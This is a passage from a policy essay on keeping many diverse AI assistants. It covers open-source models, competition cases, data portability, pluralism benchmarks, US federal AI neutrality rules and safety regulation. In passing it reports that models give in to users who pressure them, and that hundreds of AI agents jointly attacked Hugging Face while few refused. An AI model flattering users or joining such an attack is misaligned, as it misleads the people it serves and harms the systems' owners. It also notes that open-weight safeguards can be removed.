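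An earlier draft of the GSA's AI clause might have excluded open-source AI, and Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to that draft, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The R Street Institute also supports open models, and compares them to Linux, the free software that runs on most of the world's phones through Android. The EU's AI Act frees developers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. The main drawback of open weights is that people can remove a model's safeguards.

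Competition law can stop large companies from shutting out rivals. In September 2025 an American judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, in a case about Google's search monopoly. Google has since appealed. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have kept rival general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp. Both orders help smaller assistants reach users.

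Such cases can take years, and they don't test whether the competitors' models differ. But even companies with similar models decide separately whether to suppress an idea, and in Mokyr's account of Europe, that kind of separation helped protect ideas.

People may also stay with an assistant because it has built up information about them. Since 2018, EU law has let people get a copy of personal data they have provided and take it elsewhere. European regulators take this to include what people typed, but not what a company inferred about them. The right should therefore cover a user's side of old conversations, but perhaps not an assistant's notes about the user. A broader right would help new assistants compete, but at some risk to privacy, since these records can reveal a person's illnesses, debts and religious doubts.

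Portable records could also narrow the range of views people hear. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with real discussions among people and found that the models covered fewer points of view when given the user's beliefs. Someone who brought a full history to a new assistant would reveal those beliefs before asking anything. It might be better to let people transfer their work and preferences without their opinions.

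### One model with several viewpoints

If one model could offer as many points of view as several do, communities would have less need for their own. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish three kinds of pluralism that a model can have. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets:

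| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the range of reasonable views | Explains the cases for many more such streets, for more with exemptions, and for no change |
| Steerable | Adopts a particular view on request | Gives priority to access for people with limited mobility |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as people in some population do | Gives the three answers 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time |

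Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that are acceptable in public debate. It increases the flow of ideas because everyone sees other people's arguments, but they all see much the same arguments. A steerable model gives a community something like its own assistant without the cost of a new model. Distributional pluralism keeps variety among users because different people get different answers, but each person may hear only one view.

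Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how much of the range of opinion models cover. Each of 1,208 Americans gave their opinions on three of 60 questions, voted on other people's statements and rated how well answers from eight models represented their own view. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike, and counted a group's view as covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

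The average model covered 39 percent of the views, and the eight models together covered 69 percent. Someone who read all eight answers would see many more views than someone who read one, but few people would do that. If the models had left out views independently of one another, together they would have covered about 98 percent. They seem to leave out many of the same views, perhaps partly because some views are hard for any short answer to cover. Another model of the same kind would probably add little. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

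Steerable models have limitations too. *POW* (2025) found that most models it tested would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for some economically right-wing ones, although successive versions of Llama covered more of the political spectrum. A model can also reach the right conclusions for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models applying an organisation's decision policy and found that, in one field, some were about equally accurate but differed greatly in how closely they followed the policy's reasoning. A Catholic school whose assistant only imitated its past decisions might get poor advice on a new kind of case.

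Distributional models can be accurate about a population overall while misrepresenting every group in it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another choose option A. If the groups are the same size, a model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall result exactly right, even though it is badly wrong about both groups.

Modular Pluralism, an intermediate design, connects a large shared model to smaller models trained for particular communities. The large model can combine the smaller models' comments into one answer. This resembles separate groups that regularly exchange ideas, and each community could improve its own small model. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give several views, which is simpler but gives one developer control over all the views.

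Any of these designs can fail once a conversation starts. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism across a population means little if the assistant gives in to each user, and reports signs that two leading models do so when users pressure them. An assistant meant to show a user the best case from other communities would have to keep doing so after learning that the user disagrees. This would be easiest on practical questions, such as how to teach fractions.

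Commercial developers may have little reason to offer such answers, because they are longer and many people would rather be told that they are right. It is also unclear whether models can represent disagreement within a community. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found none that both met their criteria and tested Overton pluralism for a particular country or subgroup. An assistant that gave "the Catholic view" beside "the secular view" could hide disagreements among Catholics, which might be more useful to them than the comparison with secular views.

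### Neutrality rules for government AI

American policy has so far paid more attention to models' politics than to how many models there are. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which applies to language models that federal agencies buy. It sets out two principles:

- *Truth-seeking*: models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
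- *Ideological neutrality*: models must be nonpartisan, and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into their answers unless users ask for those judgments or can readily see them.

The order doesn't cover what private organisations buy, and its exception for visible judgments may allow assistants with an openly stated outlook.

Agencies have carried out the order in different ways. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both principles into new contracts. Its instructions expire after two years unless it extends them. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff guidance in May. The Pentagon issued contract templates on 20 October, and its memo calls compliance mandatory, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

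The GSA, by contrast, dropped the ban on partisan judgments from its final clause and asked for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually, according to Will. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

The law firm Baker Botts criticised an earlier draft because the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure, and because the government would keep its tests secret. A company that doesn't know what its model will be tested for has a reason to make it avoid anything that sounds political. If the company sells the same model to everyone, the public will get the cautious version too.

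The truth-seeking principle could help discovery, since a model that admits uncertainty shows people where they need more evidence. Neutrality is harder to combine with variety, because an answer can seem neutral when it leaves out minority views and slanted when it includes them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier study of perceived slant and found that people tended to see the models that covered more views as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41), though with only seven models this could easily be chance.

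Their own test suggests that a better standard is to ask people with different opinions whether an answer represents them. An automated version of the test ranked models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.88, so an agency could use it to screen models before asking people.

### Common safety rules for different models

If there are more models, more of them could have weak safeguards. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only the least careful model, even if society can benefit from the good ideas of the best one. Small developers have fewer people to test their models for dangerous abilities. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them if someone finds a serious flaw.

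The R Street Institute replies that the law can control what AI systems do without requiring them all to have the same morals. Laws on discrimination, consumer protection and negligence already apply to organisations that use AI, and legislators can add narrow rules for new kinds of harm. Systems that do surgery or engineering would need certification under the relevant profession's code. Leibo and colleagues similarly leave basic safety to the maker of the base model, while communities adjust the norms added on top.

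R Street also argues that uniformity is dangerous because one flaw could spread through billions of systems. Tieman and Markou note that when AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, hundreds worked together and few refused. They argue that nearly identical agents can fail together. A more varied population might have included more agents that refused or raised the alarm, although nobody has tested this.

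Common rules work best for harms that almost everyone recognises. Catholics, atheists, conservatives and liberals can agree that no assistant should help someone make a biological weapon, but they disagree about whether advice on abortion, drugs or leaving a religion is dangerous. A common safety rule on those subjects would impose some communities' values on the others, so the list of common rules has to be short to leave room for variety.

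Preserving disagreement among the people who rate a model's answers can sometimes make the model safer. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on such ratings. Keeping the raters' disagreements reduced toxic language by about 53 percent more than using the majority's verdict, possibly because majority voting discards objections from people who notice insults that most others miss. But help with a weapon is a much more serious problem than offensive language, and a few raters' tolerance of it shouldn't count.

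Safety rules can reduce the number of models, because a small developer may have to pay as much for a test as a large one. The EU's AI Act limits this cost by reserving its strictest duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Under guidance from 2025, someone who adapts a model normally takes on its developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most communities could therefore tailor a model without taking on these duties, but so could someone who wanted to remove its safeguards.

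The GSA clause deals with changes more directly, requiring contractors to tell the government within seven days if they make a change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards. Under a similar rule for tailored assistants, a community could change its assistant's values freely and would have to report only changes that weakened protections against a short list of severe harms. The rule would still need a test of what the assistant can do, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing.
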